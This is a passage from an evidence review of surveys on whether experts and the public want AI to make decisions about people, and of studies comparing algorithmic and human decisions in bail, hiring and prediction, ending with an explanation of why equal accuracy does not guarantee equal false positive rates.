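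Forecasts about AI making decisions about people are much rarer, but the date of at least one has passed. *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports 140 responses collected in 2017. The published results don't identify the respondents, so they may not be experts. The median respondent expected machines to be the primary interpreters of most medical images by 2024. Radiologists were still reading most scans when that year ended, so the forecast was too early. The median respondent also expected most Fortune 500 companies to hand half of their managers' work of assigning tasks and evaluating performance to AI by 2031, though 30 respondents answered "later" or "never". Both forecasts concern adoption, which depends on hospitals and employers as well as on the technology, so the miss on medical images doesn't contradict the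 evidence that researchers have lately underestimated what machines can do.

For people subject to AI decisions, a more useful forecast can be checked in 2028. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, and some 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. If they are right, someone denied a loan by a leading AI system in 2028 still won't be able to rely on its explanation, regardless of when HLMI arrives.

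### Whether to ask researchers for dates at all

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts' forecasting exercise is misconceived. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety that are normal in science. They expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed. Their own survey used an open question to ask researchers what they worry about.

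Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from researchers who had been invited to take the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he doubted that most respondents to such surveys do any careful analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions about extinction named no mechanism by which it might happen. Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey omitted the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she had. The article also notes that AI Impacts had taken money from organisations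 linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has campaigned on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Much of this concerns the extinction questions and doesn't affect the dates. Respondents to the HLMI timing question don't have to assume that HLMI will arrive, and those who think it won't can give it a very low chance in every year. Mitchell's point about the ethics conferences does matter for the dates, because researchers who study how automated decisions affect people are more likely to publish there than at the six venues AI Impacts used.

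In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It collects them anyway because even a poor forecast can refute a false belief about what researchers think, such as the belief that nobody working in AI is worried about it. It also argues that policy always rests on some guess about the future. A government that speeds up or slows down a technology is guessing at its benefits and harms, and Grace would rather it used the stated guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She says that funding has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

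The first reason is sound, but it justifies asking researchers whether they are worried more than asking them for a year. The second is a better defence of the dates, provided that anyone who uses them also reports the spread. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a bare "2047" hides the variety of opinion, but AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers, and Adamczewski's figures on disagreement come from them. Dietterich's doubt is harder to answer, because a year and a percentage don't show how carefully respondents had thought.

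## Do experts expect people to keep control of these decisions, and do they want them to?

Technology experts are split on whether people will keep control of decisions made with AI, and most of those polled expect AI to influence far more of those decisions than it does now. Their preferences are less clear, because none of the expert surveys below reports who they think should make the final decision about a job, a loan or a prison term. The American public gives the clearest answer, with fewer than one in ten willing to leave such a decision to AI alone.

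In a survey, it is easy to confuse what experts expect with what they want. A researcher might expect lenders to hand every loan application to software by 2035 and strongly disapprove. Another might welcome the change but doubt that regulators will allow it.

### What experts expect

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports a survey of technology experts that the Pew Research Center and Elon University ran in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The experts were asked whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let humans "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

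Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* reports a canvassing, a survey of invited people who are not a random sample, so its percentages describe only those who replied. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public and encouraged them to pass the link on. Of the 342 respondents who named their main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers, 15% futurists or consultants, 15% research scientists, and 7% technology developers or administrators, according to the report's method page. Some of the professors may well study AI, but the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a group expect, and a different invitation list could have reversed a split as close as 56 to 44.

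The same page describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that humans will have control, but the answer they chose was a prediction that didn't mention hope. If some of them chose it because they hoped it would come true, fewer than 44% actually expected it.

People who answered no gave three main reasons. Some said the companies and governments running these systems have little to gain from giving individuals control. Christopher Savage, a lawyer, thought AI could in theory help people decide in their own interest, but expected most systems to come from organisations that want to steer people. Alejandro Pisanty of the National Autonomous University of Mexico expected business and government to settle the matter between them. Respondents also blamed convenience. Paul Jones, a retired information scientist, pointed out that people can override a search engine's defaults but hardly ever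 do. Others thought the systems too complicated for ordinary people to control. Alan Mutter, a former Silicon Valley chief executive, doubted that the public could control software without knowing who built it or what data it relies on.

On the other side, many expected law, professional ethics and social norms to catch up, as they believed had happened with earlier technologies. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that new laws would set high standards for human oversight and that systems falling short would be shut down. Some trusted the market, since companies need to keep their customers' confidence. Jon Lebkowsky, a consultant, thought that anyone able to build AI would know how hard it is to replace human judgement. He expected developers to concentrate on supporting decisions, and he did not expect people to hand decisions about life and health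 entirely to machines. (A third group on this side said that people would have more control in some settings and less in others, which is hardly a yes. The question offered no middle option.)

The market argument looks weak for consequential decisions because it depends on the person who wants control also being the customer. Someone who dislikes a shop's recommendations can go to another shop, but the customer for a screening tool is the employer, not the job applicant, and the employer bought it partly to avoid reading applications. Lebkowsky's argument has a similar problem, because it relies on the good sense of developers, but the deployer usually chooses how much human judgement to keep. For example, the British manager who glanced at red-rated candidates before rejecting them hadn't built the rating tool. Rotenberg's prediction is the most serious of the optimistic ones, since a law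 can bind an employer who has no commercial reason to give applicants any control. However, legislatures would have to pass such laws, and somebody would have to enforce them.

J. Nathan Matias, who leads a research lab at Cornell University, argued that the question in 2035 would be which humans are in control, and whether they would answer for failures. Suppose a loan officer can overrule a bank's credit model with one click, but the borrower can't see her score or challenge it. An expert who foresaw this arrangement could have answered yes, because the loan officer can easily control the decision, or no, because the person whose life it affects can't. The published percentages don't show which kind of control respondents had in mind.

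#### A larger role for AI by the mid-2030s

Elon University ran a newer canvassing between December 2025 and February 2026, this time without Pew. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, report that 386 of more than 4,000 invited experts replied, and about 330 to 360 answered each question. The organisers found about half of the invitees through earlier studies, and the rest included AI executives, lawyers, psychologists and campaigners. So this sample isn't random either, and many respondents are not AI researchers.

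Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Another 13% expected this in 10 to 20 years, and 3% thought there would be at most modest change by 2045. The organisers then asked how much of human activity and decision-making AI would "influence, guide or control" by the time each respondent had in mind.

| Activities and decisions that AI will influence, guide or control | Share of respondents |
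|---|---|
| Nearly all | 19% |
| Most | 37% |
| About half | 24% |
| Some, but not a majority | 17% |
| Very few | 1% |
| Not sure | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 56%, the same figure as in the earlier canvassing, but this is a coincidence, since the questions were quite different. The 56% is also not strictly a ten-year forecast, because respondents who expected the change later answered for a later date.

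"Influence" is also much weaker than "decide". A screening tool influences a hiring decision whether it only shows the recruiter a score or sends the rejection automatically. An expert who expected every such tool to only show scores could still have chosen "nearly all". The question also covered daily activities, so it included choices like which route to take to work as well as decisions like how to sentence a burglar.

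The respondents' own essays are an example of weak influence. Of the 197 essay writers who said whether they had used a language model, 26% had, most of them for a small part of the work. AI influenced those essays, but it would be odd to say it decided what the writers think.

The experts' written answers are more informative about decisions than the options they ticked. Anderson and Rainie found that the experts worried most about the loss of human agency, and their summary of the essays mentions hiring, loan approvals, legal matters and medical diagnosis. Nisan Stiennon, formerly of OpenAI, thought developers would probably still be unable to make AI reliably do what its users want by the time it is powerful enough to take part in every decision on Earth. An anonymous law professor expected that most people would not notice AI was affecting them and so would do nothing about it.

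Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that asking how people will adapt to AI implies that its spread is inevitable and that democratic decisions about its benefits and drawbacks cannot affect it. Her objection applies especially to forecasts about whether people will keep control. A parliament can decide whether employers may reject applicants automatically, and a prediction that everyone will do it anyway can become an excuse for not deciding.

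#### What AI researchers expect

The best evidence on AI researchers' views comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though its questions are only indirectly about control. In that survey, 61% of respondents doubted that users in 2028 would know a leading system's true reasons for its choices. This total includes 26% who put the chance below 10% and 35% who put it between 10% and 40%. Another 20% thought the odds were about even. Grace and colleagues defined "true reasons" as a correct and understandable account of how the system reached its choice, whether or not the choice was good.

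A recruiter who can't find out why a tool gave an applicant a low score has little basis for deciding whether to overrule it. She could ignore the score and read the application herself, which would keep her in control but use up the time the tool was supposed to save. If the researchers are right about 2028, human control of typical systems will often depend on people being willing to redo the work.

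Respondents were somewhat more hopeful about 2043. The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some of the best systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording, because "at least some" is an easier standard than "typical".

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For each scenario, more than 30% of respondents chose substantial or extreme concern. The scenario in which AI with the wrong goals gains great power, and people end up making fewer of the decisions, ranked near the bottom, below AI that learns to discriminate by gender or race, for example in hiring.

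The survey team acknowledges that people may call a scenario concerning because they think it likely or because it would be terrible, and that the data can't separate the two. The answers therefore don't clearly show what experts expect or what they want. The scenario is also quite different from automated hiring. In the scenario, people lose their say because powerful systems pursue the wrong goals, whereas the employers the ICO studied reduced the human role with software that did more or less what they had bought it to do.

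### What AI researchers want

The largest of these surveys, from University College London, collected 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers in June and July 2024 and appeared in March 2026. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the survey, because researchers who develop a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility on to its users.

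The statement is about who should answer for the result, not who should make the decision. A researcher could agree with it and still be happy for software to reject job applicants unaided, as long as the developer answers for its mistakes. The wording is also ambiguous. "The people who create AI systems" could mean individual engineers or the companies that employ them, and "responsible" could mean explaining the outcome, taking the blame or paying compensation. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't rule out holding the employer who uses the software responsible.

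The survey team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and assigned each of the 3,718 written answers to up to three categories. Only 1.9%, or about 70 people, named a lack of human oversight in AI decisions. One described "widespread delegation of important decision-making to AI algorithms with little human involvement". Far more people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%).

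Much the same worry appears in some answers from other categories, which cover uncritical use of AI (3.0%), keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4.0%), and people losing agency or meaning to automation (1.0%). Adding all of these to the 1.9% puts the share at about 10% at most, and probably well below that, because the categories overlap and include other concerns.

Oversight ranks low among researchers' worries, at 1.9%, but that doesn't mean the other 98% are content to let machines decide. Someone who thinks every rejected applicant deserves a human reviewer may still worry more about deepfakes. The London researchers could name any concern. Loss of human agency came first in Elon's newer canvassing, but the organisers had asked those respondents to write about how people would cope with AI systems that play a much larger part in their lives.

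#### Accuracy against explanation

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to choose among four statements about how AI systems should explain their decisions, given a trade-off between accuracy and people's ability to understand those decisions. They took the question from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. On average, researchers cared less about explanations than the public did. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, but those based in the UK did not differ markedly from the rest on any major issue.

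The survey doesn't show why. Researchers may see little point in giving up accuracy for machine explanations because they know how unreliable those explanations are. The AI Impacts answers about 2028 fit this reading, although they came from a different sample. The difference may instead arise because a researcher can judge a model by its error rate over thousands of cases, while an applicant has only her own case and needs a reason before she can dispute the decision. If that is the reason, the people who build the tools will tend to undervalue explanations that decision subjects need.

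The two groups also differ about AI in general. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public. The researchers' answers are therefore not a reliable guide to what the public wants.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. Regulation doesn't have to put a person in charge of each case. A law could require a lender to test its model for errors and compensate the people it wrongly refuses, while still letting the model make every decision.

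None of these surveys reports what robotics researchers want. The London team drew its sample from papers in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and did not sample robotics as a separate field. Walsh polled roboticists in 2017 about what machines would be able to do, but not about whether machines should be allowed to make decisions such as refusing someone parole.

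### What the American public wants

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers the question missing from the expert surveys. It summarises a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. More would let AI assist without making the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, didn't want AI involved at all.

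The researchers recruited people online to match the population by age, gender, race and other characteristics, then reweighted the answers. The sample isn't random, and people who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans. If so, true acceptance could be even lower. Ordinary sampling flaws are unlikely to explain a result this lopsided.

It also doesn't come from people who have never tried AI. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used one every day. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, explains that people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them, and that using a tool is different from trusting it fully. For example, someone may welcome a chatbot's help with a cover letter but not want an AI system to reject their application.

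Respondents judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48% right. Daily users got 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. These scores could be used to argue for discounting the public's view, and better-informed people might well trust AI more, or less, with some of these decisions. But knowing more about AI wouldn't settle whether a prisoner is owed a hearing before another person, because that isn't a technical question.

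A more practical difficulty is that "assist" can describe a tool that in effect makes the decision. The British employer's traffic-light tool was only meant to assist the manager, but in practice it rejected the candidates it marked red by itself. The third of Americans who would accept AI's help with hiring presumably imagine a recruiter who reads the applications. Rutgers also found that 76% think employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Applicants would then know that a tool was involved, but not how closely anyone looked at its output.

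### Why people want to keep some decisions

The most detailed evidence on the reasons comes from the 2019 study by Lubars and Tan. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave each person one of 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. Participants rated their motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in an AI system to do it. They then chose a level of delegation, from 1 (the person works alone) to 4 (the AI works alone).

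Half of the participants imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking somebody else to do it. Lubars and Tan call the second version the "expert survey", but non-experts answered it, saying how much AI they would want an expert to use.

No task had an average preference for full automation. The most common choice was level 2, in which the person leads and the AI helps. The table shows some of the averages.

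| Task | Who does it | Trust in the AI's ability (1 to 5) | Preferred delegation (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a business meeting | Participant | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Diagnosing flu | Someone else | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Hiring a new employee | Someone else | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Diagnosing cancer | Someone else | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | Someone else | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Hiring a new employee | Participant | 1.8 | 1.8 |
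| Reading a bedtime story to one's child | Participant | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Serving on a jury | Participant | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Trust predicted the preferred level of delegation better than anything else did. In the version with an expert, preferred delegation had a correlation of 0.59 with trust in the AI's ability and 0.52 with trust that the AI would protect the participant's interests and share her values, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People wanted less delegation when they thought a task needed social skills or creativity.

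Risk mattered much less than Lubars and Tan had expected. Participants who thought that a failure would do serious harm, or that someone must be held accountable for mistakes, were at most slightly less willing to delegate, and the relationship was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Wanting an explanation from the AI had no clear relationship with delegation either.

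If people prefer human decisions because they doubt machines' ability, their resistance to automated decisions might fade as machines improve and people notice. Someone who wants a human to judge her loan application because she thinks, perhaps wrongly, that the software is crude could change her mind after seeing good evidence that it isn't.

Perceived ability isn't the only reason people prefer to do a task themselves. Participants thought an AI would be reasonably good at reading a bedtime story to a child, but they wanted to do it themselves because they found it meaningful. People may feel similarly about juries, since part of their purpose is to have fellow citizens do the judging. The study can't show whether they do, because participants also had very little faith in a machine's ability as a juror. Participants could even have rated machine jurors' ability lower because they objected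 to them on principle.

The Rutgers results also fit poorly with the idea that people will accept AI decisions once the technology is good enough. AI improved greatly between 2019 and 2026, and most Americans have now used it, yet very few would let it make the final decision. The two studies asked different questions of different samples, so they don't establish a trend. People may also have come to trust AI with emails and homework without trusting it any more with parole decisions.

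The scores for single tasks are unreliable because each is an average of about five answers. If one participant chose two levels higher, the average would move by 0.4, which is the difference between the scores for hiring and judging a defendant. The correlations are more reliable because they use almost 500 answers in each version, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in what people preferred.

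Participants in the hiring tasks took the position of an employer, and nobody was asked to imagine being the applicant. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places has reasons to delegate that the applicants don't share, so the preference measured in these tasks may overstate how much delegation applicants would accept.

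## Do AI systems make better decisions about people than people do?

AI systems sometimes predict better than people when the outcome is narrow and measurable, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Even for these outcomes, the field evidence is mixed. In hiring, the best experiment used AI to conduct interviews, while people still chose whom to hire. An accurate system may also predict the wrong thing or make mistakes that affect some people unfairly.

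### Consistency, speed and cost

The case for delegating rests partly on how inconsistent people are. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, magistrates decide whether someone accused of a misdemeanor can go home on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or must put up money first. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 22,000 of these cases. When similar cases were matched, magistrates reached the same result as in their own earlier case 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, not far from a coin toss. A young person's release could therefore depend on who was on duty, and one pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

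Irrelevant events also sway judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, cites evidence that some judges commit the gambler's fallacy. After deciding one case one way, they become more likely to decide the next, unrelated case the other way.

A fixed formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same recorded facts. This advantage belongs mainly to rules and statistical scores, since the language models that Roy and colleagues tested changed their choice between two resumes when the order changed. Consistency also means that a formula with a mistake repeats it for everyone it assesses, whereas a harsh magistrate affects only the people who come before him. This is one way that automated public programmes have gone wrong.

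Savings in time and money are easier to demonstrate than better decisions. Software can score 10,000 applications in far less than the 500 hours that a quick human review would take. Faster decisions can also help the people they affect. Someone waiting in a cell for a bail decision, or at home for a disability payment, is better off with a quick answer if it is as good as the slow one.

### Accuracy in bail decisions

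*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the classic evidence on accuracy, from bail decisions in New York City. Bail suits a test of predictive accuracy because the judge's decision is supposed to depend on a prediction about what the defendant will do if released. A sentencing judge must also consider punishment and deterrence, so a harsh sentence doesn't necessarily mean that the judge expected the offender to reoffend.

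The team trained an algorithm on past defendants' records to estimate each person's risk, then simulated what would have happened if the city had released people in order of risk, lowest first. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

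The judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk, not just the highest. The team also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions rather than to predict crime, and even this model did better than the judges. It presumably averaged out day-to-day inconsistencies in their decisions, which suggests that a good part of the judges' error was noise.

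#### The missing outcomes

To compare an algorithm with a judge, researchers need to know what each defendant would have done if released. They can see this only for the people the judge released. If the algorithm would have freed someone who stayed in jail, nobody can check whether freeing that person would have been a mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

An algorithm can look better than it is if researchers assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record. The judge may have jailed a man because of something the data doesn't contain, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. In that case he was riskier than the released defendants who match him in the data.

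Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because the court in effect assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 800 | 150 |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest | 800 | 120 |

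Suppose that 60 of those 100 risky defendants failed to appear. Their outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released them. If they are jailed instead, 800 people remain released, as many as the strict judge released, but with 120 failures to appear instead of 150. The algorithm has therefore chosen better than the strict judge whom to jail, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done.

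The method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, because no comparable group of released people exists. The team instead simulated outcomes for them under several assumptions. The 41.9% reduction in jailing probably depends more on these assumptions, since it requires freeing many people whom judges jailed. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

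The same problem affects other decisions, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid a loan. These missing outcomes affect how algorithms are trained as well as how they are tested. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that an algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove human bias only if those decisions were noisy enough. If recruiters sometimes hired people from a college they normally ignored, the data shows how those people performed. If they never did, the algorithm can't learn from the data that the recruiters were wrong, and it may entrench their bias.

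#### Later tests

Later research is less favourable to the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis of the New York data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with the algorithm's where they erred gave better results, but whether replacing every decision would be better depended on how one valued jailing fewer people against preventing more misconduct.

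A judge outperformed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a widely known score based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. Researchers gave it to the judge in a random subset of hearings. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) then examined how the PSA's recommendations would have performed if they had been followed automatically. They couldn't observe what would have happened under decisions the judge didn't make, so they calculated the best and worst results the data allowed. The PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge for both missed court dates and new violent crime.

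The PSA did worse than the judge mostly because it was harsher. In hearings where the judge didn't see the PSA's score, the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases, while the PSA would have recommended it in about 36%. Many of the extra defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released without paying. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also classified defendants worse than the judge. Newer models might do better, but that should be tested on real cases, not assumed from their general ability.

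The New York and Dane County results don't necessarily contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues built a custom algorithm and compared it with judges at the same release rate or the same crime rate. The Dane County recommendation had a built-in cut-off, and a score that ranks people reasonably well will still produce many needless bail orders if the cut-off is too low. So a result for one algorithm in one city is weak evidence about the product a county elsewhere has bought.

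Most tools in use are also only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend a higher score than one who didn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Simple accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can make a useless tool look good. If only 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will is right 95% of the time.

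The results of laboratory comparisons between people and algorithms depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier experiment had found that people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets, and their advantage was larger when participants weren't told after each case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get feedback that fast, so the version without it is closer to a courtroom. But participants saw only a list of relevant facts, while a judge has to pick those facts out of police reports and arguments from both sides.

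### Interviews and resumes

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment in hiring. A recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters made the hiring decisions after reviewing the interview and the applicant's test scores.

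Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to go worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and stay in it for at least a month, partly because more of them received offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to still be there after a month. This gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the match was good.

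In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gains to consistency, since the AI's interviews followed a more regular structure and drew out more job-relevant information. Among applicants who answered a survey, 3.3% of those in the AI group reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. These percentages are based on a few dozen complaints.

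The savings were less impressive. Applicants got their interviews sooner, but recruiters then took longer to review conversations they hadn't held themselves. Successful applicants started work after a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human, though the difference was only marginally significant. By Jabarian and Henkel's rough estimates, an AI interview cost between $1.30 and $3.03, and a human one cost $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one. At Philippine wages, the most expensive AI would never have paid for itself. The AI also had technical trouble in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the company.)

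This is good evidence that AI can collect information for a hiring decision. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI should make the decision, because the voice agent only supplied information.

*Better Together* (2025) tested a similar division of labour, in which an AI interviewed applicants and wrote a report for the recruiter. Recruiters who saw the reports chose candidates with weaker resumes but whose skills the AI rated higher, so the reports influenced their choices. Of 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview, only 1,108 completed one. Those who did may have wanted the job more, and a recruiter can mistake the effect of that motivation for the effect of better information.

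#### Language models as screeners

When a language model does the screening itself, researchers can test for bias more easily than for the quality of its decisions. They send the model pairs of job applications that differ only in a name that signals race or gender, so any difference in the results must come from the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models this way, with more than 24,000 pairs each. An older model favoured white applicants. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by about 2 points, while the newer models favoured women or showed no gender gap.

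An employer therefore can't assume that a language model has the biases of the society that produced its training text, or that an audit of last year's model applies to this year's. A bias in the opposite direction is also unfair to the applicants it disadvantages.

Equal averages can hide unequal treatment too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from a public employment service's semi-automated matching system. Overall, the groups fared about equally, but disparities appeared when the auditor looked separately at salary levels, ages and combinations of characteristics. A system could favour women for low-paid jobs and men for well-paid ones and still pass a test that compared only their total referrals. The auditor couldn't determine how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from the staff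 using it.

An unbiased screener could still choose badly, as the models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* sometimes did. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a specialised hiring model and rated their performance on resumes as decent, with the potential to support human decision-makers. To show that such models choose better than recruiters, an employer would have to hire some of the people rejected by each and see how they performed, which few employers would pay for.

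### Outcomes that resist prediction, and targets that miss the point

Bail decisions concern the next few months, but many other decisions depend on how someone's life will go over several years. Predictions of that kind were poor in the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. In the challenge, 160 teams used thousands of facts about each of about 4,000 American families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes, such as the child's grades at age 15 and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes, and a simple model with four variables did almost as well.

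The best of 160 teams, with thousands of variables, barely improved on a prediction made from four, so the limit probably lies in the records rather than in the software, though today's software might get somewhat more out of them. Data that stops at age nine doesn't include a parent's later job loss or a good teacher at 13. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, and suggest that this is because few facts are recorded about each defendant.

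In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan use such limits to make a general argument against predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Developers justify these systems by their accuracy, but the paper argues that this isn't enough because the same faults recur across applications. These include outcomes that are hard to predict and a mismatch between what the system predicts and what the institution cares about.

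Courts want to prevent crime, for example, but the data usually records arrests. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and a neighbourhood with more police will have more arrests for the same behaviour. A tool can therefore predict arrests very well and still be wrong about who is dangerous. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats this as a question of validity, social scientists' term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. In hiring, the company in the interview experiment counted recruits as successes if they started work and stayed a month. A model trained on that target might learn to prefer people with no better offers, who are not necessarily the best at helping customers.

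Even a correct prediction may not be enough to choose the right response. If a defendant is likely to miss court because she has no car, jailing her would ensure that she attends, but giving her a ride to court might also work.

Defenders of prediction can reply that people face the same difficulties. A recruiter can't foresee an applicant's next five years either, and a judge who worries about crime also sees mostly arrests. This reply is fair when an institution has to predict anyway, but weaker when it could avoid predicting, for instance by paying a benefit to everyone who meets a test of present need.

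### Why accuracy does not settle fairness

Suppose that a tool predicts the right thing and is equally accurate for two groups of defendants. It can still wrongly flag innocent members of one group far more often than those of the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Her result comes from an identity that holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions:

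FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that goes on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags by mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. The reoffending rate is 50% in Group A and 30% in Group B. In both groups, 60% of the defendants the tool flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it flags 70% of those who reoffend (a TPR of 0.7).

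| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | about 233 | 140 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | about 47% | 20% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B, even though nobody programmed the tool to treat the groups differently. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members, and a fixed share of those flags is wrong. Group A also has fewer non-reoffenders, so the wrong flags fall on a larger share of them.

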